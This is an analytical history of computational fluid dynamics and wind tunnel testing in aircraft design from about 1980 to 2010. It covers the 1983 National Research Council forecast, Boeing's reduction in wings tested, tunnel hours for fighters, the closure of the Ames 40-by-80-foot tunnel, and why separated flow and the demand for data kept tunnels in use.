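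How much designers relied on computers depended on the flow. Raimo Hakkinen of McDonnell Douglas told Ballhaus that airliner wing designers had relied almost entirely on the tunnel in the 1960s but now used it to verify the final candidates. Engineers could evaluate a wing by computer in as little as 24 hours, while building and testing a model took several weeks, and in one recent project design costs had fallen by a factor of 15. For fighters, whose flows are full of vortices and separation, Richard Bradley of General Dynamics estimated that computers accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the aerodynamic design effort. Both men were describing their own firms in private letters or conversations, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that computers had begun to replace tunnels for comparing candidate wings before 1985.

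Ballhaus wrote that codes normally could not reliably predict the absolute drag or lift of a given shape, but were good at showing how a change in the shape affected the flow. An engineer first ran the code on an aircraft with known tunnel results, adjusted it until it matched those results, and then applied it to a new design fairly similar to the old one.

Heavy reliance on computing also pushed tunnel tests later. Structural engineers and other groups cannot finalise their designs until tests have confirmed the aerodynamics, so a problem found late in the programme costs more. Dassault and some American companies dealt with this by having a separate team look for improvements by computer while the main project went ahead without depending on them. The project manager could then accept or refuse what the team found.

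### The 1983 projection

The fullest revision of the forecast is the National Research Council's *The Influence of Computational Fluid Dynamics on Experimental Aerospace Facilities* (1983). NASA and the Arnold centre had asked for a study of how CFD would affect test facilities over the next fifteen years. Arnold wanted it as a basis for deciding which facilities to use, modify, build or close. Ronald Smelt, a retired chief scientist of Lockheed, chaired a committee of twelve, most of whom worked for aircraft, engine or computer firms or taught engineering. Its members included Chapman, by then a professor at Stanford, and MacCormack.

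The committee held three two-day meetings in 1982, at Arnold, Ames and a NASA centre in Cleveland. They projected the speed and cost of computers and the efficiency of algorithms, and collected data on the cost of tunnel tests. The designers on the committee compared computation with tunnel tests for each task in developing an aircraft. The committee expected each level of equations to reach designers on the following schedule.

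| Method | Status in 1983 | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear potential | In wide design use for over a decade | Already mature |
| Nonlinear methods without viscosity | In design use since the late 1970s | Mature in the 1980s |
| RANS | Research, mainly on wing sections and simple bodies | Limited design use in the 1980s, wide use in the 1990s |
| LES | Early research on the simplest flows | Little practical use even in the late 1990s |

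A RANS calculation for a whole aircraft at flight Reynolds number would need 2 to 9 million grid points. The committee thought researchers could run one by about 1988 and designers could run them routinely five to ten years after that. LES was much further off. An LES run for flow in a straight channel, with a little over a million points, took 20 to 40 hours on the fastest computers of the day.

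The committee shared much of the 1975 paper's optimism about cost. It expected computers to become 30 times as cost-effective in fifteen years and algorithms to improve by about the same factor, which together would make a given RANS calculation roughly 1,000 times cheaper. That is a tenfold fall every five years, the same pace as in the invented example of crossing cost curves in the previous section. The committee nevertheless forecast "no appreciable reductions in testing", although the crossing curves alone would suggest a sharp fall. It called direct cost comparisons "not meaningful".

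They reached this conclusion by looking at what the tests were for. The major aircraft programmes of the 1970s, among them the Boeing 747 and the F-15 fighter, had each used between 10,000 and 20,000 tunnel hours. At roughly $1,500 an hour, that is $15 million to $30 million, against development costs of $1 billion to $2 billion. An airframe maker risked nearly the whole company on each new aircraft and bought tunnel tests largely as insurance. Suppose a project had a tunnel bill of $30 million, and an undetected aerodynamic error would cost the full $1.5 billion at risk. Giving up the tests would save money on average only if it raised the chance of such an error by less than 2 percentage points, which few designers in 1983 could have promised.

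The committee expected designers to judge CFD first by whether it increased their confidence in the design, then by how complete its information was, how early it arrived, and finally how much it cost. It proposed measuring a calculation's cost "per unit of flow information per unit of confidence". A low-cost calculation is of little use when confidence in it is close to zero, as it was for the separated flow around a fighter at a steep angle. Running the same code a hundred times does not raise confidence, because every run uses the same turbulence model and so has the same error. The committee expected turbulence models to improve over ten to fifteen years but not to solve the problem fully.

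Tunnels had errors too, which the committee listed at length, but engineers had compared tunnel results with flight for decades and knew which corrections to apply. To build a similar record for CFD, a company would have to run calculations and tunnel tests side by side on the same aircraft for ten or twenty years, which would itself use tunnel hours. The committee even expected CFD to create new work for tunnels, because engineers needed measurements at flight Reynolds numbers to check RANS codes. No tunnel then operating in the United States could supply these measurements, but NASA's National Transonic Facility, a very cold, high-pressure tunnel that was nearly ready, would do so.

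Developers of the F-16 fighter used nearly 12,000 hours of wind tunnel time between 1971 and 1982. The committee estimated that only about 15 percent of those hours dealt with attached flow, the kind that codes of the time handled best, so more than 10,000 hours would have remained even if computers had taken over all of that work. Airliner designers had been developing codes for attached flow for fifteen to twenty years, but the committee found no evidence of large reductions in tunnel testing for the latest airliners.

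Engine makers had greatly increased their use of computers, but the test hours for each new engine stayed roughly constant because the makers kept adding tests, such as those for icing or swallowed sand. The committee expected engine designers to keep using better calculations to improve performance.

The committee did forecast large changes in the use of tunnels. It thought that testing would gradually concentrate on conditions where CFD was unreliable, and that designers of re-entry vehicles, who already relied heavily on calculation, would be among the first to trust CFD fully. It expected managers to need most or all of the fifteen years to accept CFD as "the primary design tool". That put their acceptance in the late 1990s, about a decade after the date in the 1975 article. The committee did not expect tunnel hours to fall as a result, because a tunnel collects data points efficiently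 once a model of the final shape exists.

The report has no minority statement, so Chapman put his name to a forecast with a later date than his own and much the same amount of testing by that date. A committee report does not show, however, how readily each member agreed.

### From a required speed to a machine at Ames

The committee's figures were less favorable to the hardware part of the 1975 forecast. The committee put the rise in computer speed between 1955 and 1985 at a factor of 10⁴, an increase the 1975 forecast had required in about ten years. It also projected that computers would reach about 10 billion operations per second on typical flow calculations in the late 1990s, which is 40 times the design speed of ILLIAC IV. For that to be 10⁴ times the machine's working speed, ILLIAC IV would have had to run at no more than 1 million operations per second, or 0.4 percent of its design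 speed. That is hard to believe, because its users credited it with ten times the power of conventional computers. Chapman himself supplied the projections of computer speed in an appendix to the report.

The committee blamed the market for the slower growth in computer speed. Large scientific computers had been the industry's main product in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1983 they were a very small part of it, and manufacturers had less reason to make them faster. A laboratory that wanted a much faster machine for aerodynamics could not just wait for one. The study group in Tennessee had already found that available computers, or new ones with normal growth, could meet every need it examined except that of CFD.

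NASA responded with a dedicated facility, the Numerical Aerodynamic Simulator. Two Ames engineers, Victor Peterson and Ronald Bailey, had spoken to the Tennessee group in 1977 about the next major step in computational aerodynamics and future computers. The group thought manufacturers could already build a special computer for three-dimensional flows that ran at a billion operations per second. After the troubles of ILLIAC IV, Marschner and Young sensibly recommended funding design studies but delaying construction until researchers had simulated the design on existing computers and written most of the software.

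By 1983 NASA planned to complete the simulator in 1987. The National Research Council committee described the target speed of a Japanese project, between tens of billions and several hundred billion operations per second, as 10 to 100 times the simulator's design speed, which implies that the simulator was to run at a few billion. Ames opened the facility in 1987 with a Cray-2, a commercial computer with four processors. The Cray-2 arrived close to the date forecast in 1975, but if that forecast used the design speed of ILLIAC IV as its baseline, the Cray-2 ran at less than 1 percent of the speed the forecast had called necessary.

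## Wings tested and tunnel hours, 1980 to 2010

Aircraft designers had already begun to change how they worked by the time Ames opened its simulator with the Cray-2. Over the next twenty years, airliner makers moved most of their comparisons of candidate wings from wind tunnels to computers. Total tunnel hours per aircraft did not fall in proportion, and for military aircraft they seem to have risen.

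### The work that moved to computers

The figures usually quoted are from Boeing, which tested 77 wings for an airliner programme around 1980 and about ten for later ones. They are usually credited to a 2005 paper by three Boeing engineers, Johnson, Tinoco and Yu. Each wing has to be designed, machined and mounted, so testing nearly 90 percent fewer saves months of work.

Computers probably account for only part of the decline. Engineers understood flow near the speed of sound much better by 2000 than in 1980 and would have needed to test fewer wings anyway. The number tested also depends on how much a new wing differs from the last one. Still, the direction of the change agrees with what Hakkinen told Ballhaus about airliner wings in 1982.

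Malik and Bushnell (2012), in *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, describe design practice in 2009. The director of NASA's Langley Research Center had asked how far simulation could replace test facilities over the next 10 to 20 years, and the editors compiled answers from seventeen outside experts, including Kraft and Boeing's Tinoco. Engineers designed the cruise shape of a conventional airliner entirely by computer, mainly using nonlinear potential codes coupled to a boundary-layer calculation, Euler codes and RANS. They then confirmed the design in the tunnel near the end of the programme, testing the leading configuration and perhaps one or two variants. Engineers had also begun to work this way when fitting engine inlets to an airframe for flight near the speed of sound.

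This is close to the top of the scale Perrier had suggested, a level Ballhaus called very rare in 1982. By 2009 it was normal, but only in cruise and only for familiar kinds of aircraft. The tunnel was still the main source for an aircraft's full set of data points, and calculations supplemented it. Missiles were a partial exception, because some fly in such a narrow range of conditions that a few data points cover it. Malik and Bushnell add that some military programmes had fixed a vehicle's outer shape by calculation alone, though they don't name any.

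Tunnel hours fell by a smaller proportion than the number of wings tested. A 2004 RAND Corporation study, which Malik and Bushnell summarise, surveyed the industry and found that CFD had cut test hours by about 50 percent for tasks such as comparing and refining transport aircraft in cruise. Boeing's cut from 77 wings to ten would have saved 87 percent of its hours if every wing had taken the same time in the tunnel. Either the remaining wings each got more tunnel time, or Boeing had cut its hours by more than the firms in RAND's survey as a whole.

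Computers also supplied data that tunnels could not. For NASA's Ares I rocket, engineers measured most of the forces in tunnels but calculated the effects of the exhaust plume, the detailed loads along the body, and the flow at Reynolds numbers of up to about a billion. They first checked the codes against tunnel results, and they used grids of 70 to 200 million cells. These calculations supplemented the tunnel tests and did not replace any of them.

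Kraft finds that, outside commercial aircraft, simulation had made the most difference in weapons release. A bomb or missile dropped from a wing falls through disturbed air and can swing back into the aircraft, so the Air Force has to show that each combination of weapon and aircraft is safe. In 1988 engineers at the Arnold centre calculated the flow around an F-15E fighter with its full load of weapons and pods. The calculation used the Euler equations and about a million grid points, and took less than eight hours of processor time. Combined with tunnel data, the results predicted the weapons' paths well enough to guide flight tests safely.

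Later projects saved money in a similar way. Combining calculation with testing cut the cost of tunnel models for the F-22 by more than $8 million, and calculations for the Joint Strike Fighter made one set of weapons tests in the tunnel unnecessary, saving about $1 million. Kraft calls these success stories anecdotal, and they come from his own centre. The savings are also small next to the $1 million to $3 million a day that a fighter programme can spend.

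### What people expected

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Wind Tunnel* (1989) brought the F-15 calculation to a wider public. It said CFD was completely changing how aerospace vehicles were developed, and ranked it in importance with the invention of the wind tunnel. The Air Force then had 110 kinds of bombs, missiles and external tanks, and thousands of possible pairings with aircraft. Clearing one of them by wind tunnel alone could take up to three years. An Arnold manager said the centre could do it in three months with calculation added, and that the Air Force would halve its flight testing in some cases.

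The article was enthusiastic about CFD but described it as a complement to the wind tunnel, and most of the people it quoted agreed. Kraft, who then managed a technology branch for the contractor that ran Arnold's tunnels, said that calculation, ground tests and flight tests each had limitations that the others could make up for. Arnold's chief scientist, Donald Daniel, said that setting up the grid and solving the flow for the F-16 had at first taken a year, and that researchers would be working on turbulence for the rest of the century.

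Joseph Shang, a technical manager at the Air Force's Flight Dynamics Laboratory, made the boldest claim, calling simulation "a valid, inexpensive alternative to wind tunnel testing" for new designs. He based this on calculations for the X-24C, an experimental re-entry vehicle of 1974, that reproduced the results of earlier tunnel tests. Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one, because engineers can see when their calculations are wrong and keep adjusting the grid.

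The article's cost figures were also mixed. Arnold spent about $4 million a year on computing, and the head of its facility technology division had documented a little over $2 million in savings for customers. He estimated another $8 million in intangible savings, mostly from avoiding risk to test equipment. His stronger argument was that computers had made new work possible, since he thought half of his team's simulated tests could not have been done any other way.

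NASA hoped to have a computer at Ames that could do a trillion operations per second by the end of the century. If the 1975 forecast was based on ILLIAC IV's design speed, it had called for 2.5 trillion in the mid-1980s.

Some of the people who wrote flow codes found the idea of replacement funny. Chawner (2022), in *Will the Wind Tunnel Replace the Computer?*, reprints a parody with the same title that circulated in photocopies among the CFD group at General Dynamics in Fort Worth in the late 1980s. It carries Robert Coopersmith's byline and, according to its footer, appeared in an AIAA student journal. The parody is written as an article from January 2096, when aircraft designers depend on codes so complicated that no human understands them. The most accurate code is so expensive that nobody has ever run it. Its name, FLO-1234.5, is a joke on Jameson's numbered FLO programs.

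Two researchers then discover that blowing air past a small wooden aeroplane in an enclosed tunnel gives "reasonably accurate predictions" of what the codes would compute. One drawback is that a smooth model can't reproduce the separate points of a grid. Another is that the tunnel leaves out artificial viscosity, a fictitious friction that programmers add to keep a calculation stable. But the cost of computing has been rising exponentially, and if that continues, nobody will be able to afford it. The author doubts that tunnels will ever replace computers completely, because an aeroplane designed without a computer is unbelievable.

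The parody reverses the 1970s argument step by step, with extrapolated costs, a young technology that is already surprisingly good, and a polite assurance that the old one will survive in some role. It also reverses von Neumann's idea of the tunnel as a computing device by making the tunnel imitate the computer. Its jokes about grids, potential flow and artificial viscosity are for specialists. Chawner, who generated grids for a living, recalls that it gave his whole group a good laugh, so by then at least some people in the field could laugh at the forecast. He also remembers that people went to the tunnel for good data in those years.

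In the 1990s, according to Kraft, the enthusiasts of the 1970s became mid-level managers and pressed for simulation to replace or reduce testing. Some defence programmes cut their test budgets in anticipation of the promised savings, usually without funding the simulation that was supposed to produce them, so both testing and simulation fell short. By the early 2000s the predictions had clearly not come true, and simulation lost credibility. Kraft worked in the field throughout that period, but he gives no figures for how many programmes cut their budgets this way.

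### Tunnel hours by programme

Published tunnel hours for named aircraft are rare. The available figures, along with some less precise statements, fall into civil and military groups.

| Aircraft | Tunnel testing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | | |
| Boeing 747 | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | National Research Council |
| Boeing 777 and 787 | Extensive, but significantly less than for earlier designs; no hours given | Malik and Bushnell |
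| **Military** | | |
| F-15 | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | National Research Council |
| F-16, 1971 to 1982 | Nearly 12,000 hours | National Research Council |
| F-35 | Essentially no fewer hours than the F-22 a decade earlier | Kraft |
| **Not specified** | | |
| A major fixed-wing aircraft, about 2010 | About 22,000 hours | Kraft |

Citing Mark Melanson's 2008 paper on fifty years of testing requirements, Kraft writes that the average number of tunnel hours for developing commercial and military aircraft kept growing in the thirty years after Chapman's 1979 lecture. Over the same period tunnels became at least four times as efficient, according to a 2009 paper by Kraft and Arthur Huber. In the summary of his article, Kraft makes the milder claim that a new aircraft took as many hours in 2010 as one had twenty years earlier. Both claims about hours can be true if most of the growth came in the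 1980s.

The growing average seems to conflict with the statement in the report on Langley that the amount of tunnel testing fell over four decades, partly because of CFD. Part of the conflict comes from comparing total testing with testing per aircraft. American firms had about 60 military aircraft programmes in development in the 1950s, while an engineer starting a career in 2010 could expect to work on one or two new designs in a lifetime. With so few programmes, the country's tunnels can stand idle even if each aircraft needs more hours than its predecessor.

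That does not explain the 777 and 787, which needed less testing than earlier airliners. But Kraft's average covers commercial and military aircraft together. Airliner hours may have fallen while fighter hours rose by more, which would fit Kraft's view that commercial development was one of the two areas where computing had worked best. The average would also rise if firms stopped developing simple aircraft, which need few hours, and kept developing complicated ones. Melanson and Kraft, who reported the growing average, both contributed to the Langley report.

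The best available evidence suggests that computers reduced wind tunnel testing for airliners by an unknown amount and did not reduce it for fighters.

### How fewer wings and more hours fit together

Comparing candidate wings accounts for very little of the data needed for an aircraft. In the first section's example, testing a wing at six speeds and twenty angles of attack, with its control surfaces fixed, gives 120 data points. At that rate, testing ten wings instead of 77 saves about 8,000 points, or about 0.3 percent of the roughly 2.5 million that Kraft says are needed to describe an aircraft's stability and control. The percentage understates the hours saved, because changing models also takes time, but it shows why the number of wings tested can fall sharply with little effect on total testing.

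The hours can be worked out roughly in the same way. The National Research Council's range for a 1970s programme has a midpoint of 15,000 hours. Malik and Bushnell estimate that cruise design makes up less than 20 percent of the aerodynamic development effort for a large transport. Suppose that it took a full 20 percent of the tunnel hours, or 3,000, and that computers then cut this by half, as RAND found, to 1,500. If the whole campaign nevertheless grew to Kraft's 22,000 hours, all the other testing must have grown by a factor of

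$$\frac{22{,}000 - 1{,}500}{15{,}000 - 3{,}000} \approx 1.7$$

Because each hour produced about four times as much data, engineers would have collected nearly seven times as many data points for those other tasks as they had in the 1970s. Even if computers had taken over the remaining 1,500 hours of cruise testing, the campaign would still have needed 20,500 tunnel hours.

The calculation mixes civil and military figures, and 20 percent is a share of effort, which may differ from the share of hours. But the result doesn't depend much on that number. The National Research Council estimated that about 15 percent of the F-16's hours dealt with attached flow, and with that share, other testing would have grown about 1.6 times. In either case, the hours that computers were good at saving were a small part of the total, and growth in other testing outweighed them.

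Most of that growth was in data for each configuration. Electronic flight controls need accurate force data over the whole range of flight, and certification requirements had become stricter. Malik and Bushnell estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 data points for an airliner, well below Kraft's figure, which again suggests that military aircraft needed more.

Test managers also planned their campaigns by the hour. Kraft writes that when tunnels became more productive in the 1990s, customers used the same number of hours to collect more data, which is why the F-35 campaign was no shorter than the F-22's. If 2.5 million data points took up all of a 22,000-hour campaign, engineers were recording one about every half-minute. People at several aircraft companies told Kraft that they never used a large fraction of the data and kept it as a "security blanket" in case something went wrong later.

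If they were right, tunnel hours are a poor measure of how much testing an aircraft needed, because they reflect how much a programme chose to buy. A manager who needed only 15,000 hours may have bought 22,000 because the extra hours were a cheap way to reduce risk. So even if the total stayed constant, computers might have been able to replace more of the work. They may also have saved some hours already, but nobody knows how many the F-35 would have needed without them.

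The hours are also hard to compare. A tunnel hour can mean an hour in which a model occupies the test section, including installation and adjustment, or an hour with the wind on. Kraft mentions occupancy hours as one measure of work but doesn't say whether his 22,000 hours are of that kind. A programme that counted only running time would appear to need much less testing than one that counted occupancy, even if both did the same work. And because the United States started so few new aircraft after 1980, a single programme such as the F-35 can change the average substantially. These problems would make a trend of a few percent meaningless, but the fourfold rise in efficiency with no fall in hours is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

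### The tunnels that closed

Many tunnels closed in these years. Langley alone shut 22 between 1980 and the time of the study, including twelve hypersonic and seven transonic tunnels. Malik and Bushnell name computing as one reason and give four others: old tunnels had become expensive to maintain, NASA had started charging users for them, industry was developing fewer aircraft, and engineers understood transonic flow better. They don't estimate how much each contributed.

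A national study in 1994 recommended building new subsonic and transonic tunnels for about $3.2 billion, but the country built none of them. The recommendation came almost a decade after the date in the 1975 forecast, which suggests that the study's panel did not expect computers to make tunnels unnecessary soon.

The largest tunnel to close was at Ames itself. It had opened in 1944 with a test section 40 feet high and 80 feet wide, large enough for a full-size fighter. In the 1980s NASA gave it more powerful motors and added a second test section, 80 by 120 feet, driven by the same fans. NASA dedicated the enlarged complex in December 1987 and shut it in October 2003.

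Mort (2020), in *The World's Largest Wind Tunnels*, a NASA history of the complex, attributes the closure to changes in the agency's missions and priorities. NASA was moving money from aeronautics to space, and its aeronautics budget fell from a peak of more than $1.8 billion to less than $600 million in 2008. Ames had already cancelled an order for new fan blades in November 2001, although the old ones had cracked and engineers had repaired them only temporarily. Mort does not list simulation among the reasons.

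The way NASA charged for the tunnels made matters worse. Until then NASA had paid for research in the complex itself. Under the new rule, called full-cost recovery, customers had to cover the direct cost of their tests and a share of the year's maintenance and overhead. The price of an hour was then

$$p = d + \frac{F}{h}$$

where $d$ is the direct cost of an hour, $F$ the fixed cost for the year and $h$ the number of hours that Ames planned to run. When a customer leaves, $h$ falls, the price rises for the others, and more of them leave. A customer who was the only one in a given year had to pay all of $F$.

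In an account that Mort prints, Mark Betzina, who managed the tunnels for years, says this rule reduced their use and so led to the closure. However, the rule took effect in October 2003, the same month as the closure. Customers may have left in anticipation, but use must have been falling already. Mort gives two likely causes, fewer new aircraft in the 1990s and less NASA-funded research.

NASA had not consulted the Army, which was one of the complex's main customers and had helicopter tests planned there. The Army's research director at Ames took his objections up the chain of command, and in September 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense declared the complex mandatory for developing future helicopters and ordered the Air Force to reopen it. The Air Force leased it from NASA in February 2006, refurbished it and had it running in 2007 as a remote site of the Arnold centre. The Air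 Force charged government users only the direct cost of their tests and added a 59 percent surcharge for commercial users. NASA's price had been about five times the Air Force's, though Mort warns that this estimate may be too high.

The reason was helicopters, which engineers find especially hard to study either on a small model or on a computer. A rotor blade can meet shock waves as it moves into the wind, then stall half a turn later as it moves away from the wind at a steep angle. The blade also bends as it turns. A test therefore has to match the Mach number, the Reynolds number and the blade's flexibility at once, which is hardly possible at small scale. Mort writes that CFD had had only limited success with these effects, especially for new designs with no earlier measurements to draw on.

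## Why wind tunnels stayed in use

By 2010 computing had exceeded many of the projections in Chapman's 1979 lecture, as Kraft acknowledges, yet a new aircraft still took about as many tunnel hours as before. Malik and Bushnell give two main reasons. Computers could not produce answers fast enough to guide a design outside cruise, and turbulence models were unreliable in separated flow. Kraft adds causes that have little to do with fluid mechanics, such as how companies organise development and how little tunnels cost compared with everything else. Forecasts need to account for these causes too, because a better turbulence model would not give managers a reason to stop using tunnels if they saw no gain in doing so.

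### Separated flow

Most of the data a designer needs come from conditions in which the flow separates somewhere on the aircraft, such as landing with flaps down, a hard pull-up or flight with ice on the wing. The turbulence models gave different results for the combat drone in the first section, and models that give the same result can still be wrong.

NASA tested one such flow for a workshop in 2004. Air passed over a smooth hump on a wall at a Reynolds number of about one million and separated roughly 65 percent of the way along it. Engineers sucked air in through a slot near that point to shorten the separated region, and the flow rejoined the surface 0.94 hump lengths from the front. Malik and Bushnell report that three RANS turbulence models all put the reattachment at 1.1 hump lengths, making the separated region about 50 percent too long, while a large eddy simulation put it at 0.95.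 The shape is too simple for a bad grid to explain the error. The RANS models underestimated how strongly eddies mix fast air into slow air, so the calculated flow reattached too far downstream. Because the three models agreed, an engineer could not have found the error by comparing them with one another.

Errors of this kind affect an aircraft's weight. Malik and Bushnell show calculated and measured pressures on the wing of a four-engine airliner in roughly the conditions of a 2.5 g pull-up at its maximum design Mach number. The pressures agree fairly well near the fuselage, where the flow is mostly attached, and differ more farther out, where more of the flow separates. Structural engineers size the wing for loads like these and need to know them to within a few percent. If the estimate is too high, the airliner carries unnecessary metal for its whole life. If it is too low, the authorities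 may certify the aircraft only at a reduced take-off weight until the maker strengthens the wing.

LES did well on the hump but required far too much computation for designers to switch to it. Philippe Spalart of Boeing and colleagues estimated in 1997 that LES of a plain wing at a Reynolds number of 10 million would need about 100 billion grid points and 5 million time steps. They expected it to be a grand challenge for the computers of 2045. To reduce the computation, some researchers used RANS near the surface and LES in the separated region. One such calculation, for an aircraft's nose landing gear, ran on 1,200 processors for two months, and Malik and Bushnell judged that it still needed three or four times the resolution.

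Wind tunnels also have trouble with separated flow. Kraft writes that many fighters needed bigger control surfaces or a stronger structure after flight tests, despite full tunnel campaigns. He suspects the rules for scaling a model's results up to the aircraft, which engineers derived in the mid-1970s from attached flow on airliners. On a fighter at a steep angle, at least five lengths matter, including the radius of the wing's front edge and the width of the vortex that forms there, and it is unclear whether they all scale together. Separated flow therefore can't explain by itself why tunnels stayed in use. Designers kept using them because their faults were familiar, while those of computation were larger or harder to predict.

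### The demand for data

Even with a perfect turbulence model, computers would still have had to produce a great deal of data. On a modern fighter, computers move the control surfaces, and the engineers who program them need to know how much force each movement will produce at every speed and attitude. Kraft finds it ironic that better onboard computers have raised the demand for tunnel data. The same has happened with airliners, for which Malik and Bushnell mention systems that reduce the load on the wing in manoeuvres and stop the pilot from leaving the safe range of flight.

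Kraft cites estimates that computing the 2.5 million data points for an aircraft's stability and control would take between 100 and 1,200 years with the tools of 2010, or between 21 minutes and about four hours per point. A programme that could run a thousand cases at once would need about a year at most, so the obstacle is the price of that much computing.

The cost of a calculation did not fall as steadily as the economic case of the 1970s implied. Kraft writes that by 2010 a calculation for a complete aircraft commonly used 30 to 50 million grid points and included viscosity and unsteady flow. It still took less than eight hours of processor time, as had the much simpler F-15E calculation of 1988. An hour of processor time became much cheaper between 1988 and 2010, but designers used much of the gain for better calculations, which left less for running more of them.

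Engineers' time also limits how quickly a computational study can be done. Malik and Bushnell estimate that an infinitely fast computer would shorten a realistic study by only 30 to 50 percent, because a skilled person still has to prepare the geometry, build the grid, check intermediate results and interpret the output. This limit matters most when each calculation needs a new grid. If a team wants a thousand data points on one configuration, it can spread much of the preparation over all of them.

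It may also be unnecessary to calculate every point separately. In a method from 2008 that Kraft describes, a program simulates the aircraft flying one or a few complicated manoeuvres, and engineers then fit a mathematical model to the forces. In its simplest form, such a model for the pitching moment would be

$$C_m(t) \approx C_0 + C_1\,\alpha(t) + C_2\,\dot\theta(t) + C_3\,\delta(t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of attack, $\dot\theta$ the rate at which the aircraft pitches, $\delta$ the deflection of the elevator, and the four constants come from the fit. A single manoeuvre passes through a great many combinations of these quantities, so a few long simulations could stand in for a large table. Real fits need nonlinear terms as well, and they are most likely to fail when the flow separates and the forces change abruptly. Kraft thought that the method made CFD a reasonable source of stability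 and control data. Tunnel engineers were developing their own version, in which the model flies a simulated mission while the tunnel changes speed and pressure to match.

### What a data point costs

A tunnel test is expensive to prepare and cheap to continue. Suppose that the tunnel costs a fixed sum $F_t$ for each configuration, mainly for the model, and then $c_t$ per data point, while CFD costs $F_c$ to set up and $c_c$ per point. The tunnel is the cheaper method beyond

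$$n^* = \frac{F_t - F_c}{c_c - c_t}$$

data points, provided that a computed point costs more than a measured one.

In about 2018 Aerospace America reported that a detailed metal model with moving parts might cost $1 million and that running a tunnel can cost $20,000 an hour. According to Malik and Bushnell, a large tunnel can record a new data point every couple of seconds, so the running cost is about $11 a point, rounded here to $10. CFD is assumed here to cost $50,000 for preparing the geometry and grid, plus $200 a point. On these figures, the tunnel is cheaper above 5,000 data points ($950,000 / $190). If a computed point costs only $20, that threshold rises to 95,000.

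These figures fit the way work was divided between wind tunnels and computers. A designer who wants 120 data points on a candidate wing would pay about $1 million in the tunnel and $74,000 by computer, which is a strong reason to compare wings by computer even if the assumed CFD prices are several times too low. A team that wants 500,000 points from one model would pay $6 million in the tunnel, against about $100 million by computer at $200 a point or $10 million at $20. Real campaigns spread the points over several models, which raises tunnel costs and narrows the gap.

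The tunnel's price per data point is uncertain. Malik and Bushnell give a rough estimate of "as low as $50 per data point" for a large set of data, which may or may not include the cost of the model. The price also depends on the time between readings. Kraft's 22,000-hour campaign implies about half a minute per point, so at $20,000 an hour each point costs about $176. The table shows the break-even for each price, with the fixed costs unchanged.

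| Tunnel cost per point | Basis | Break-even at $200 per computed point | Break-even at $20 per computed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Aerospace America's hourly cost, one point every two seconds | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| $50 | Malik and Bushnell's low estimate, assumed to exclude the model | About 6,300 | None; CFD is always cheaper |
| $176 | The same hourly cost, one point every half-minute | About 39,600 | None; CFD is always cheaper |

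Once computed points become cheaper than measured ones, the tunnel loses its cost advantage no matter how many points are needed. It is unclear whether this had happened by 2010, because the published figures leave the prices uncertain by a factor of more than ten. The formula also assumes that a computed point is as good as a measured one. That is nearly true in cruise, but near stall a $20 computed point may be worthless.

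Wind tunnels also improved, but this did little to protect them from competition with computers. In the invented example from the account of the 1975 forecast, tunnel costs rose by 5 percent a year and the cost curves crossed after 13.6 years. Kraft reports a fourfold gain in tunnel output, which would cancel about 28 years of such increases. But even if tunnel costs had stayed flat, the curves would have crossed after 15 years, because computing was improving so much faster.

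Better measurement was the more important improvement in tunnels. To find the loads on the structure, engineers used to build an expensive model with hundreds or thousands of pressure holes early in the design, and they seldom built another when the shape changed. Pressure-sensitive paint lets them update the loads as the design develops. CFD also improved tunnel testing, because engineers use it to plan tests and to correct for the effects of walls and supports. For one small air-launched decoy, fins designed by computer let the Arnold centre get good data from a smaller, cheaper tunnel.

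### Why agreement with an experiment proves little

Kraft accuses his field of fooling itself about validation. Conference papers regularly show a calculation that matches an experiment, and others in the field have used these matches to argue that CFD can do the work of a wind tunnel. Edward Tinoco of Boeing, whom Kraft quotes, sets a harder standard, asking whether a company's whole process gives good answers for a range of cases "when run by a competent engineer", preferably cases whose results nobody has yet measured.

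A series of drag prediction workshops, which began in 2001, came closer to that standard. Different groups calculated the drag of the same airliner shape, which had already been tested in several European tunnels. According to Malik and Bushnell, the standard deviation of the predictions was 35 counts among a core group of codes, compared with a variation of four counts among the tunnel campaigns. Designers wanted accuracy to one count. A typical airliner has a few hundred counts of drag in cruise, so 35 is roughly a tenth of the total. The flow was mostly attached, which is the kind RANS predicts best. Small areas of separation, including one where the wing meets the body, accounted for part of the spread.

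The workshops show how a single comparison between a code and an experiment can mislead. When many codes give widely scattered results, some will match the experiment by luck, and those matches are the ones likely to be published. The scatter shrank in later workshops as participants gained experience and used much finer grids. The four-count difference among tunnels may also understate their error in predicting free flight, because engineers apply similar corrections in every tunnel and could introduce the same error in all of them.

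A code that works for one kind of aircraft may still fail for the next, because the constants in its turbulence model suit the flows used to fit them. NASA relied on tunnels for its Orion crew capsule as much as the Apollo engineers had in the 1960s, even though the two capsules have closely similar shapes. David Schuster of NASA told Aerospace America that the agency had expected to do virtually all of the aerodynamic analysis by CFD. Differences from Apollo in size, materials and other features led it to use tunnels as well. Schuster added that combining the two methods gave a much more refined analysis than tunnels alone would have done.

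Validating computer codes also creates a need for tunnel tests, as the National Research Council committee had expected. To find out why a turbulence model fails, researchers need not only the forces on the object being tested but also the velocities and turbulent stresses throughout the flow and an exact record of the conditions at its edges, which an ordinary product test doesn't supply. Malik and Bushnell's contributors expected that developing better turbulence models and building confidence in them would require more tunnel testing. Aircraft companies have compared their codes with tunnel and flight results for years, but each knows mainly where its own software works. Malik and Bushnell write that most of this knowledge is of little use for finding the causes of errors.

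Kraft thinks this kind of accumulated knowledge explains why CFD succeeded in commercial aircraft and in the release of weapons from military aircraft. In both areas, one organisation controls the whole process, keeps a permanent staff who build and use the codes, and remembers past failures. Developers of new military aircraft, by contrast, use a mixture of proprietary tools that nobody can carry from one programme to the next.

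This is a plausible account of the split between airliners and fighters, but airliners also have flows that are easier to calculate, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. Weapons release is a better test because calculation became routine there even though the flow is badly disturbed. However, making a flight test safe requires less accuracy than predicting drag to one count.

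### Certification and reliability

Some wind tunnel tests continue because they are part of aircraft certification. Malik and Bushnell write that CFD would soon be ready to replace the tunnel for cruise "except for flight-certification issues". Their contributors agreed that, for cruise, designers used tunnels only for a final check of the configuration. This check was part of the certification process, so dropping it would require changing that process.

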